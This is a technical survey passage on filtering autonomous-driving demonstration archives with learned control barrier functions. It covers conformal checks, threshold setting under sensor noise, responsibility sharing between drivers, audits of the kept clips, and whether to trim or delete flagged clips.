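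The experiments tested the learned barrier as a runtime filter. In a simulation where a simple car model had to avoid a fixed obstacle, a cloned policy finished 48.9% of its runs safely without the filter and 98.3% with it. With a barrier trained through a learned model of the dynamics, it finished 94.6% safely. A fixed obstacle can't produce the lucky outcomes described above, so these results provide little evidence about traffic. The paper states that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

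### Fitting a barrier to safe demonstrations

Earlier work tried to prove that a learned barrier was valid. The 2020 method of Robey and colleagues looks for a smooth function h that meets three sets of constraints:

- h is at least m₁ at the demonstrated states, except those close to the edge of the demonstrated region.
- h is at most −m₂ at points sampled from a thin layer around that region.
- Each recorded state and action satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin m₃ to spare.

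The third constraint uses the expert's own action as evidence that an acceptable action exists.

These constraints apply only at individual points, so the proof also has to cover the states between them. It uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how much h can change per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within ε of a sample, h is at least m₁ − Lε throughout the region, so it stays nonnegative if ε ≤ m₁/L. Similar bounds cover the other two constraints. In the paper's two-dimensional example, m₁ is 0.1 and ε is about 0.017, so h may change by at most about 6 per unit of distance near the demonstrated states.

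If all the bounds hold, h is a valid CBF in the region that the demonstrations cover. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the size of a reachability grid. The researchers checked every condition in the two-dimensional example. They also learned barriers for a pair of aircraft, including one barrier learned from people steering the aircraft in a web simulator, and tested these barriers in simulation.

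Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the method to imperfect vehicle models and sensors. They tighten the barrier inequality by the largest effect that model and measurement errors could have, so the proof depends on the bounds for those errors being correct. Their algorithm accepts a barrier that meets the conditions "satisfactorily", and they note that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

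The method also replaced the sampled layer of unsafe points with states at the edge of the expert data. An edge state is one that few other states count among their nearest neighbours. In a lane-keeping test in the CARLA driving simulator, the method relabelled 40% of the expert's states as unsafe. One run of the resulting controller ended in a collision on a course that was not in the training data. For screening, the larger concern is that states at the edge of the data can be safe. The longest following distances in an archive lie at the edge just as the shortest do, so a driver who leaves an unusually large gap could receive a negative score.

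### What a conformal check covers

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to estimate how large a model's errors are likely to be. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies it to barriers learned from demonstrations, replacing Lipschitz bounds, which may be very loose for a neural network. The method draws new states from three sets: those labelled safe, those labelled unsafe, and the expert states where the barrier inequality should hold. It measures how badly the network violates its constraint at each state and takes a high percentile of these violations.

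Suppose the check uses the 99th percentile of the violations at 1,000 independent held-out states from each set. For each set, the formula then gives 99% confidence that at most about 1.9% of further states from it have a violation larger than that percentile. If the percentile is zero or negative, then with the same confidence at most about 1.9% of those states violate the constraint at all.

This statement applies to individual states, not whole drives. A 20-second clip at 10 Hz contains 200 frames, so a rate of 1.9% allows almost four violations per clip on average, and they could all fall within the same critical second. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so an engineer should draw the held-out frames from different clips. The check also assumes that the labels are correct, so if the safe set contains tailgating, a network that classifies tailgating as safe will pass.

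The published algorithm computes the percentiles, uses them as safety margins to retrain the network, and returns the retrained version, but the probability statement applies to the network before retraining. A final check of the retrained network on fresh data would fix this.

The larger margins helped most when data were scarce. In simulations of a simple steered vehicle, they raised the share of safe runs from 90.5% to 98.8% with 1,000 training samples. With 10,000 samples, 99.4% of the method's runs were safe, slightly below the 99.7% for the version with fixed margins.

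### When unusual counts as unsafe

Another group of methods treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a cloned policy that estimates how likely each action is in the demonstrations. At each demonstrated state they sample random actions, pick out the unlikely ones, and predict the state each would lead to one step later. They then train the barrier to be positive at the demonstrated states and negative at the predicted ones. This suits the method's original purpose of keeping a learned policy in states that its training data covered.

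The method mislabels some states where trajectories lie close together. Suppose one driver follows a lorry at 25 m/s, and the method samples sudden braking at 6 m/s² as an unlikely action. A tenth of a second later the car would be travelling at 24.4 m/s at almost the same gap, and the method labels that state unsafe. Another driver in the archive may have been in the same state during ordinary driving, in which case the state also has a safe label. Busy motorway recordings contain many such overlaps.

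Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, found this effect in simulation. Their method, the conservative CBF, requires data with both safe and unsafe labels. During training, it lowers the scores of states that randomly sampled actions would reach, without labelling those states unsafe. The table shows how a cloned policy performed with different runtime filters at reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. One version of the task provided exact positions and the other only images.

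| Runtime filter | Positions: reached goal | Positions: collided | Images: reached goal | Images: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 21.8% | 98% | 36% |
| Ordinary learned CBF | 95.2% | 0% | 68% | 6% |
| Conservative CBF | 95.4% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 9.6% | 3.4% | 96% | 14% |

With exact positions, the in-distribution barrier almost always kept the policy from reaching its goal. With a different, hand-designed controller, it led to a collision in every run. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to closely spaced trajectories, whose safe states overlapped with states the method had labelled unsafe. With images, which were further apart, the policy usually reached its goal. The method can work in simple settings. It kept 92.9% of runs safe in the obstacle test by Tayal and colleagues.

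### Inferring what experts avoid

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) addresses hazards that are hard to define in advance, such as tailgating. The method requires safe expert demonstrations, a simulator, and a reference controller that pursues the same goal but ignores safety. If the controller keeps entering states that the experts avoid, the method infers that those states are dangerous.

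One method starts by simulating the reference controller and training a classifier to distinguish the simulated states from the experts' states. It then simulates the controller again, blocking actions that lead to states the classifier rejects, and retrains the classifier on the resulting states. After several rounds, it uses the classifier to label new simulated states and trains a neural barrier function on those labels.

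Label quality made a large difference. In a simulated drone task, the learned barrier allowed collisions in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% for a barrier trained on correct labels. For a simple car model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.3%. Lindemann and colleagues' method had a collision rate of 69.3% in the same car task. All these tests used a few state variables and fixed hazards.

The learned barrier function also depends on the reference controller. If the controller would never leave a five-second gap, the method learns nothing about whether such gaps are safe. If the experts differ from the controller out of habit or comfort, the method treats the difference as a safety constraint.

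### Why an accurate classifier can be a poor barrier

A useful barrier function has to fall gradually as the safety margin shrinks, and a network trained only on safe and unsafe labels does not learn how fast it should fall. Suppose the safety score is the output of a perfect classifier, which is +1 for every safe state and −1 for every unsafe one. A driver who approaches an obstacle too fast might produce the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. With γ = 0.1, the residuals are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −1.9. Every label is correct, but the test gives no warning until the driver has left the safe set.

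Even a correct classifier can accept states where a crash is unavoidable if "unsafe" means only that the vehicles are touching. The bare gap has the same fault. Robey and colleagues raised a related objection to an earlier method that separated safe from unsafe states with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. They objected that the training did not ensure there was an action that could keep the system in the learned set.

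Yang and Sibai tested two uses of a classifier in a drone experiment. When they used it directly to reject actions, 24.2% to 32.1% of runs ended in a collision, depending on how finely they searched the possible actions. When they used a barrier trained on the same classifier's labels, 17.1% did. Part of the difference may come from the coarseness of the search, because the finer search led to fewer collisions. In a simpler task where the robot could stop instantly, both approaches avoided every collision.

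The barrier methods add training terms for the barrier inequality, and Tabbara and Sibai also penalise large changes in score between successive states. An engineer can check a learned score for abrupt changes by plotting it along a few recorded approaches to an obstacle. If the score stays flat and then drops suddenly, its residuals will be of little use, even if its labels are accurate.

### The circularity of learning from unscreened driving

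Castañeda and colleagues assume that every demonstration is safe and leave the meaning of "safe" to the person who provides the data. They also exclude states from which failure is inevitable, even if it has not happened yet. The methods of Robey, Lindemann, Yang and their co-authors also assume safe demonstrations. This assumption is reasonable when an engineer has collected data from careful experts, but not when a filter is screening an archive to determine which demonstrations are safe.

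Very short gaps were common in the drone recordings of German motorways. A barrier trained on all of that driving learns to give short gaps positive scores, so steady tailgating passes the check at every step. If the method also treats unusual actions as unsafe, a driver who brakes to open up the gap may fail. The filter measures how closely driving matches the recordings, so using it would reinforce tailgating.

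Rare dangers are less of a problem because an in-distribution barrier might flag a near-crash as unusual. It would probably also flag good emergency braking, unfamiliar junctions and driving in snow. The barrier could therefore be useful for choosing clips for human review, but deleting every clip it flags would remove many of the recoveries that a policy needs in its training data.

An engineer could train the barrier on a small subset of clips that people have checked. The barrier would then reflect the reviewers' standard of safety instead of the archive's, so the reviewers need explicit criteria, such as a minimum time gap. A small subset covers few situations, and most of these methods give low scores to safe driving that the subset does not contain. The checked clips may be more useful as a test set. The engineer could train on other data and run the conformal check on states from the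 checked clips, which would reveal a barrier that classifies tailgating as safe.

Simulated failures provide the unsafe examples that recordings lack. Tabbara and Sibai enlarged the obstacle during data collection so that their data contained both safe and unsafe paths. A driving simulator can make the lead vehicle brake suddenly or send a pedestrian into the road. However, the labels are only as reliable as the simulated behaviour, and a barrier may learn features of the simulator that are absent from real traffic.

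Physics-based labels do not depend on what drivers usually do, but they are useful only if they account for what the other driver could have done, not just what was recorded. Suppose a car follows another at 25 m/s with a gap of 17.5 metres, or 0.7 seconds. The lead vehicle never brakes, so the recorded clearance stays at +17.5 metres and a method trained on recorded clearance classifies the gap as safe. In a simulation where the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs a gap of 25 metres to avoid a collision, so the score is −7.5 metres.

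For tailgating and late braking, simulated braking is therefore a better starting point than any of the learned barriers. It requires only positions, speeds and a few explicit assumptions, and its results do not depend on how common bad driving habits are. Learning makes more sense when those measurements are missing. For example, a network trained on computed labels could score camera footage in which vehicles have not been tracked, although its scores would still depend on the assumptions behind the labels and would include additional prediction errors.

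| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Suitability for screening logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated escape manoeuvres | Positions, speeds, braking limits, assumed behaviour of others | Valid under the stated assumptions | Good first choice for short gaps and late braking |
| Reachability on a grid | The same, with few state variables | Valid apart from grid errors | Practical for one or two vehicles |
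| Constrained fitting (Robey and colleagues; Lindemann and colleagues) | Dense, safe demonstrations and a vehicle model | Valid near the data if every bound holds | Poor for unscreened archives |
| Conformal check (MS and colleagues) | Independent held-out states with trusted labels | Limits the share of violating states, not of unsafe drives | Useful for testing a learned score |
| In-distribution barrier (Castañeda and colleagues) | Safe demonstrations | None for the trained network | Finds unusual clips for review |
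| Inverse constraint learning (Yang and Sibai) | Safe expert demonstrations, a simulator and a reference controller | None for the trained network | Possible for hazards without a formula, if the experts are vetted |
| Conservative CBF (Tabbara and Sibai) | States labelled safe and unsafe | None | Possible with computed or simulated labels |
| Value-guided barrier (Tayal and colleagues) | Recorded transitions and a failure measurement | Only with exact learning and dynamics | Compares drivers in similar states, but may reward luck |

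## Setting the threshold and measuring the filter's errors

The residual test passes or fails each step, but an engineer has to decide whether to keep the whole clip. Rejecting a clip if any step fails is unreliable, because every recorded score contains measurement error and a clip has many steps in which that error can cause a failure.

### What noise does to the residual

Suppose each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The residual h(k+1) − (1 − γ)·h(k) combines two of these errors, so its standard deviation is

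σ·√(1 + (1 − γ)²).

With σ = 0.2 metres and γ = 0.1, the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.27 metres. A driver who holds a steady score of 3 metres has a true residual of 0.3 metres and should pass every step, but the noise makes about 13% of the steps fail. If the steps were independent, an 80-step clip would have about a 1 in 86,000 chance of passing them all.

Neighbouring residuals are correlated because they share a measurement. An error that raises h(k+1) raises one residual and lowers the next, which makes a clip even less likely to pass without a false alarm. Errors that persist from frame to frame make false alarms less likely. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel, the standard deviation of the residual drops to 0.09 metres, and only about 2% of these clips fail. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how errors are correlated over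 time as well as on the sensor's accuracy in metres. An engineer needs to measure the noise in the residual itself, starting with stretches where the true score is constant, such as a wait behind a parked car.

The problem is worst when the score is near the limit. At a steady score of 10 metres, fewer than 1% of clips would fail, even with independent errors. Scores that include speed are also noisier than position errors alone would make them. An error of 0.2 m/s at 30 m/s changes the braking-distance score by 0.75 metres.

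Public datasets differ greatly in noise. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same thresholds to four of them. In the training data of Argoverse 2, recorded from cars, 11.7% of road users appeared to accelerate or brake harder than 6 m/s². The figure was 9.6% in the Lyft dataset, where some recorded speeds reached almost 100 m/s, and 1.3% in nuPlan. In DeepUrban, recorded by drones, it rounded to zero. Much of this apparent harsh driving is probably noise, so a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

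### Four ways to judge a whole clip

Smoothing replaces each residual with an average over several steps. Over five steps, most of the independent errors cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 0.27 to 0.05 metres. However, smoothing can hide brief violations. For example, one step at −1 metre and four at +0.3 metres have an average of +0.04 metres.

With a tolerance ε, a step fails only if its residual is below −ε. When ε = 0.7 metres, fewer than 1% of the steady clips fail. But the condition becomes h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(k) − ε, so a driver who uses the full tolerance at every step can pass while the score settles at −ε/γ, or −7 metres here. A filter with a tolerance therefore needs a separate lower limit on the score.

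A minimum-duration rule fails a clip only after several failing steps in a row. If the rule requires three, all three residuals must be negative, so their sum must be negative too. For the steady driver, the probability of a negative sum is about 0.04%, and at most 3.4% of the clips would then fail. The rule misses a severe violation that lasts only one or two steps.

The fourth option adds up the violations:

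V = Σₖ max(0, −r(k)).

Noise alone adds about 1.4 metres to the sum over the 80 steps, so the limit has to be higher. The sum captures both a single severe step and many mild ones, but it grows with the length of the clip, so it should cover a fixed time window.

| Rule | False failures among steady 80-step clips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any failing step | Almost 100% | Rejects safe driving near the limit |
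| Five-step average below zero | Almost none | Can hide a brief violation |
| Tolerance of 0.7 m | Under 1% | Lets the score settle at −7 m |
| Three failing steps in a row | At most 3.4% | Misses a severe violation of one or two steps |
| Summed violation above 3 m | Under 1% | Depends on the length of the window |

These figures assume independent errors in the scores, and the first, third and fifth also assume independent residuals. For tailgating and late braking, summing the violation and setting a separate limit on the score seems a reasonable default because it catches both sustained and sudden failures.

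The effect of a minimum duration depends on the behaviour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) searched drone recordings of German motorways for pairs of cars that broke the RSS distance after at least 0.6 seconds of safe driving. It found 32,398 cases without a minimum duration and 11% fewer (28,881) when the violation had to last 0.6 seconds, so most of the violations were not momentary glitches. For braking, which is briefer, *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) examined more than a million car-following observations from NGSIM, a set of US traffic recordings. With a threshold of −0.5 m/s², it found 492 braking events using a minimum duration of one second, and too few to analyse at the other minimum durations it tried.

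### False alarms from simple thresholds

Accurate measurements can also trigger false alarms, because ordinary driving sometimes produces values that look dangerous. The 100-Car study, a US project that recorded everyday driving, used about 20 thresholds to find candidate events and had trained analysts check the video. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports over 120,000 triggers, of which about 11,500 were valid. For each valid event, the trigger for time to the vehicle ahead produced five false alarms, the one for hard acceleration or braking produced two, and the one for sudden steering produced 51.

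A single vehicle accounted for about 65,000 of the steering triggers, probably because of a hardware or data fault. Counting failures by vehicle would expose a problem like this before anyone reviews a clip. Dropping the steering trigger would have lost the 17% of valid events that set off no other trigger, so Sudweeks instead trained a classifier on the shape of the steering signal. The classifier removed 42% of the false alarms and kept 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes.

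The SHRP 2 study later ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5.5 million trip files. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, an algorithm based on deceleration had the highest share of valid crashes and near-crashes. But hard braking is often the correct response to danger, so a trigger that finds near-crashes well does not identify which driver caused them.

### How ordinary drivers fare against formal rules

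Even with accurate measurements, a filter can reject too many demonstrations if its rule is stricter than normal driving. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* describes the three-second following rule as widely accepted, while Germany fines drivers only for gaps below 0.9 seconds. At 25 m/s, these are gaps of 75 and 22.5 metres.

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, tested the three-second rule on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They divided the distance to the vehicle ahead by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds, capped the result at 1, and averaged it for each driver in each recording. Of the 14.3 million resulting scores, just over half were exactly 1, and almost 80% were at least 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 2.25 seconds. The mean score was 0.867. Drivers with nobody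 close ahead also scored 1, so compliance among drivers who were following someone must have been lower. The number of scores rose slightly at the bottom of the range because of perception errors in which detected vehicles overlapped.

Other studies report very different rates of violation. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that German drivers were below the safe distance about 8% of the time, a higher rate than in an earlier study because it included a one-second reaction time. In a driving-simulator experiment, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time they spent following cars, but only 13.2% of the time they spent following trucks. Filtering at 1.5 seconds would therefore also change the mix of traffic in the training set.

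| Source | Rule | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Three-second gap throughout | Almost half of driver averages |
| Kruber and colleagues | Gap never below 0.9 s | 31% of vehicles |
| Simulator experiment | Gap of at least 1.5 s behind a car | 28.3% of following time |
| *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* | Safe distance with one-second reaction | About 8% of driving time |
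| Kurenkov and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | Time to collision of at least 2 s | 0.42% of road users |

The rows are not directly comparable because some count vehicles and others count time. The unit also matters for a filter, because if drivers break a rule 8% of the time, rejecting every clip that contains a violation can remove far more than 8% of clips. Before adopting a rule, an engineer should run it on a sample and count the clips it would remove.

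### Fitting the limits to human driving

One response is to fit the filter to how people drive. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) kept a simple geometric barrier between two cars and learned the functions α that limit how fast the cars may approach it. Their training penalises an α that would forbid a recorded action. It also penalises large parameters, because a steep enough α would permit every action. A saturating function limits the influence of drivers who are far from any danger.

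The learned limits then restrict what the other driver might do in a reachability calculation. A standard worst-case calculation assumes that the other driver will try to cause a collision, so it can treat a car in the next lane as a threat. The learned limits reduced the share of unsafe states on the computation grid from 10.9% to 9.8%. On NGSIM recordings, the lowest safety value was −0.38 in the worst-case calculation, −0.37 with the learned limits, and +0.13 when the calculation assumed that both cars would brake as hard as possible in a straight line. A filter with its threshold at zero would flag some driving under the first two assumptions and none under the third.

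A simpler way to use human driving is to set the filter's threshold from clips that reviewers have judged safe. The threshold should apply to whole clips, because even a low failure rate per step can make most clips fail. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this problem when estimating the clearance of planned trajectories. Its conformal method uses the worst error in each driving session, so errors within a session can depend on one another in any way. The method requires only that the sessions be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

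For screening, the method would compute one violation score for each of, say, 199 safe clips from different drives. If the threshold is set at the 190th smallest score, a new safe clip has at most a 5% chance of rejection, averaged over the choice of calibration clips. This limits false alarms but does not measure how many unsafe clips the filter misses. In Chang and Ahmed's test on 300 nuPlan sessions, between 93.3% and 96.7% of the held-out clearances met the predicted bound, against a target of 90%. Each session supplied only one planned trajectory, so the test did not show how well the method works for long sessions.

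The main objection to fitting the threshold to driving data is that it builds human habits into the standard. If drivers spend 28.3% of their following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds, a threshold that passes 95% of that time has to lie below 1.5 seconds, even if the physics requires a longer gap. A percentile threshold fitted to each fleet also rejects the same share of driving from a careful fleet as from a reckless one. Leung and colleagues assume that the drivers are safe, as do most methods that learn barriers from demonstrations, so fitting their limits to an unscreened archive would be just as circular.

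Some calibration also seems reasonable. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people accept small departures from the rules and that automated vehicles need similar flexibility. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". A compromise is to derive the ego driver's limits from reaction time and braking, and to use recordings to estimate what other drivers are likely to do. The recordings also show how much normal driving a given limit would reject, but they do not determine the limit.

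### Sharing responsibility between road users

A driver may fail the test because another car cut in, so a filter needs a way to divide the responsibility. Let D be the rate at which the score would change if neither of two drivers accelerated, braked or steered, and let c₁ and c₂ be the changes that their actions add. The barrier inequality requires

D + c₁ + c₂ + α(h) ≥ 0.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, split this into one condition for each driver:

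cᵢ + ½·(D + α(h)) ≥ φᵢ, with φ₁ + φ₂ ≥ 0.

Adding the two conditions gives back the original inequality. With φ₁ = φ₂ = 0, the drivers share responsibility equally, and a positive φᵢ requires more from driver i. A neural network learned these values from recordings in Boston. The network assigned more responsibility to a following driver than to the one in front, and more to a driver waiting at an intersection than to one already crossing.

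A worst-case rule instead requires each driver to satisfy the inequality whatever the other does. On held-out human driving, Cosner and colleagues found violation rates of 44.0% with this rule, 8.1% with an equal split and 9.5% with the learned split. They also used each rule to control a car in 120 simulated scenarios. Safety violations occurred in one scenario (0.8%) with the worst-case rule, one with the learned split and three (2.5%) with the equal split. That difference is too small to rank the rules, but the 44.0% violation rate on human driving shows how much normal driving a worst-case rule can reject.

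A data filter can more roughly separate failures caused by another driver from the rest by recalculating the next score as if the other car had kept its lane and speed. Suppose the score falls from 10 to 7 metres when a car cuts in. With γ = 0.1, the lowest passing score is 9, so the residual is −2. If the recalculated score is 9.6, the residual becomes +0.6, so the failure comes from the other driver's manoeuvre.

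The driver still has to respond. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that under RSS, a driver is responsible for an accident if they did not respond properly once the situation became unsafe. But the ordinary residual can be too strict about that response. Suppose a cut-in leaves both cars at the same speed, with a 1.5-second headway score of −8 metres. To pass the filter, the driver must raise the score by 0.8 metres in the next tenth of a second, which requires braking at more than 5 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² raises it by only about 0.47 metres. A fairer rule would allow a reaction time and then require a steady recovery at a lower rate.

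The filter must also check the ego driver's cut-ins. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. A filter that checks only the vehicle ahead would miss these lane changes. RSS, by contrast, has a rule against cutting in recklessly.

Assigning responsibility still requires some judgement. In one crash that Cosner and colleagues analysed, a car turned into the path of another, which kept accelerating. They judged the turn irresponsible but ultimately blamed the accelerating driver, and described their analysis as subjective. The learned split assumes that the recorded drivers shared responsibility acceptably, so it also reflects their habits.

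### What the filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose an archive has 100,000 clips, 1% of them unsafe, and the filter rejects 90% of the unsafe clips and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe clips | Safe clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Kept | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Filtering reduces the unsafe share from 1% to 0.106%, but only 15% of the removed clips are unsafe. If the archive had started with 0.1% unsafe clips, the same filter would remove 90 unsafe clips and 4,995 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its rejections would be correct. Safe clips are so common that most rejections are false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low.

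False alarms tend to cluster in particular situations, so a filter that loses only 5% of the safe clips overall can still remove most of the safe examples of one situation. Suppose busy motorway merges make up 3,000 of the safe clips and account for half of the false alarms. The filter would then remove 2,475 safe merging clips, more than four-fifths of the total. An engineer should therefore report false alarms separately for each type of road, weather and manoeuvre.

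The detection rate needs its own test, using unsafe clips that reviewers found without using the filter. If the filter detects 45 of 50, the estimated rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The filter could therefore miss about 30 to 220 of every 1,000 unsafe clips.

### Auditing the clips that remain

A random audit of the kept clips measures the remaining risk directly. If a share p of them is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

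p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 3,000 clips finds no unsafe ones, the upper bound on the share of unsafe clips is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This still allows about 94 unsafe clips among the 94,150. The filter in the example leaves slightly more than 94, so an audit of this size would find about three on average and would find none about 4% of the time. One unsafe clip in the sample would raise the upper bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%.

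The bound applies to the archive as a whole. If night driving in rain makes up 1% of the archive, the audit contains about 30 such clips, and finding none unsafe gives an upper bound of about 10% on the unsafe rate in those conditions. Clips from the same drive tend to share faults, so the sample should come from many drives.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe clip. If they recognise 80%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Sudweeks warns that reviewers probably become less alert when real events are rare, and unsafe clips are rare in an audit of filtered clips. Mixing in clips already known to be unsafe would show how many the reviewers miss.

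### Demonstrations from an adversary

These error rates assume that nobody chose the clips to defeat the filter. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) lists data poisoning and backdoors among the threats to learned systems. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful training examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears in the trained system only when a particular trigger is present.

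A supplier who knows the safety score can select demonstrations that pass it but are harmful in ways it does not measure. A 90% detection rate on ordinary unsafe driving does not show how many of these clips the filter would catch. A random audit that finds no harmful clips is also only limited reassurance, because the clips it could miss may be enough to teach a behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

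Data from an untrusted supplier therefore need checks that do not depend on the same score or on measurements the supplier controls. An engineer can recompute positions and speeds from the raw sensor data, apply a second test that the supplier has not seen, and audit each supplier separately. Recording who collected each clip, and with which vehicle, lets the engineer remove a supplier's data if a problem appears later.

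## Deleting, trimming, reweighting or correcting flagged demonstrations

A failed clip often contains a few seconds of bad driving and much more that a policy could usefully copy. An engineer can delete the whole clip, cut out the bad stretch, give that stretch less weight in training, or replace the driver's actions in it with better ones. Some training methods also use the bad stretch as an example of what to avoid. Clips that failed only because of sensor noise or a cut-in that the driver handled well should stay as they are.

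### Deleting a clip or part of it

Deleting a flagged clip requires no vehicle model and almost no computation, but it also discards the safe driving in the clip. For example, deleting a 20-second clip that contains 2.5 seconds of unsafe driving also removes 17.5 seconds of safe driving.

The same problem occurs with robot arms, where one recording may show a failed grasp followed by a successful one. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes individual pairs of observation and action instead of whole recordings, and reports an average improvement of 15.4% across several benchmarks. Its test for bad samples would not suit driving, because it penalises slow progress towards the goal, even when a driver is braking for a queue. A residual could replace that test. Any such measure needs checking against a trained policy, since *CUPID* (2025) found that intuitive measures of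 quality can do worse than random selection. *CUPID* instead removes demonstrations according to their influence on the policy's performance.

### Where to start the cut

The cut has to begin before the first failing step, because the action that caused the failure came earlier. With a score of relative degree two, the faulty action is at least one frame back, and human error can put it further back. For example, a driver who brakes a second late may pass every step during that second, so trimming only the failing steps would leave the late approach in the training data. Starting the cut one reaction time before the first failure is a reasonable default.

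Two published methods use fixed margins. One is *ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023), which learns a safety score from clips that end in a crash. For a clip of L steps and a model that reads T steps at a time, it labels the first L − 2T steps safe and the last step unsafe, and leaves the rest unlabelled. With L = 100 and T = 20, the first 60 steps are labelled safe.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model that produces text as well as a path. In simulation, an expert program takes over when, for example, it predicts a collision within one second. Training ignores the model's driving in the second before each takeover but still teaches the model to describe the coming hazard. The full method scored 89.72 on a driving benchmark, 4.93 points above its baseline, and raised the average time to collision by 11.76%. It also trained on the expert's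 driving after each takeover and added a stage of reinforcement learning, so these figures do not isolate the effect of ignoring the last second.

The length of the cut also depends on how far ahead the policy predicts. Many policies output a path several seconds long, so a training sample taken well before a mistake can still contain the mistake. Suppose the cut covers seconds 11.0 to 13.5 of a 20-second clip recorded at 10 Hz.

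| Path the policy predicts | Samples in the clip | Samples that contain part of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame only | 200 | 26 (13%) |
| 4 seconds | 161 | 65 (40%) |
| 8 seconds | 121 | 91 (75%) |

Removing all of these samples is simple but discards a lot of usable data when paths are long. The alternative is to keep each sample and exclude the points from second 11.0 onwards from its loss. The sample at second 8 then still provides 2.9 seconds of driving to learn from. The points after the mistake must also be excluded, because they continue from a position that the car reached only through the mistake.

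In either case, the engineer should mark samples as excluded and leave the frames in place. If a program deletes the frames and joins the frames on either side, the car appears to jump forward, and the policy may receive a history that never happened.

### Keeping the recovery

The samples that begin after 13.5 seconds show the driver recovering and should stay in the dataset. Recovery steps can satisfy the discrete-time condition even while the score is negative, so a residual-based filter can often keep them without special treatment.

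A cloned policy can only copy corrections that appear in its data. If every example shows a generous gap, a policy that drifts too close to the car ahead has no example of how to restore one. Recoveries also expose the policy to dangerous situations, but behaviour cloning learns which action to take in a given state, so an example of braking at a short gap teaches the policy to brake there, not to create the short gap.

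*SAFER* deliberately produces recovery examples in simulation. Weaker driving programs and scripted errors lead the car into mistakes, and an expert program labels every state with the action it would have taken. One scripted error delays braking, but only when the expert could still stop afterwards. A policy trained on the expert's labels completed 85.1% of its test routes, but only 38.6% without a collision, so recovery examples alone did not make it safe. In recorded human driving, the driver's own recovery may be the only available example of how to correct the mistake.

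### How deletion thins out difficult scenes

Correctly flagged clips and false alarms both tend to cluster in dense traffic, at merges and after cut-ins, so deleting flagged clips removes more data from the scenes where driving is hardest than from easier ones.

| Scenario | Clips before | Share flagged | Clips after deletion | Share of archive, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open motorway | 8,000 | 2% | 7,840 | 80.0% → 83.9% |
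| Dense traffic | 1,500 | 20% | 1,200 | 15.0% → 12.8% |
| Merges and cut-ins | 500 | 40% | 300 | 5.0% → 3.2% |

Deleting the flagged clips removes only 6.6% of the archive's clips, but 40% of those showing merges and cut-ins. If trimming instead keeps 60% of the samples in each flagged clip, the loss for merges and cut-ins falls to 16%.

*Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, the 2021 study that added barrier constraints to its training loss, is a real example of such thinning. The team first removed all lane changes. They then removed scenes with impossible speeds for the vehicle ahead, which occurred when another car cut in, left the lane or merged and the radar switched to a different vehicle. The remaining data suited their task of following a car within one lane, but a policy trained on them would have no example of responding to a cut-in.

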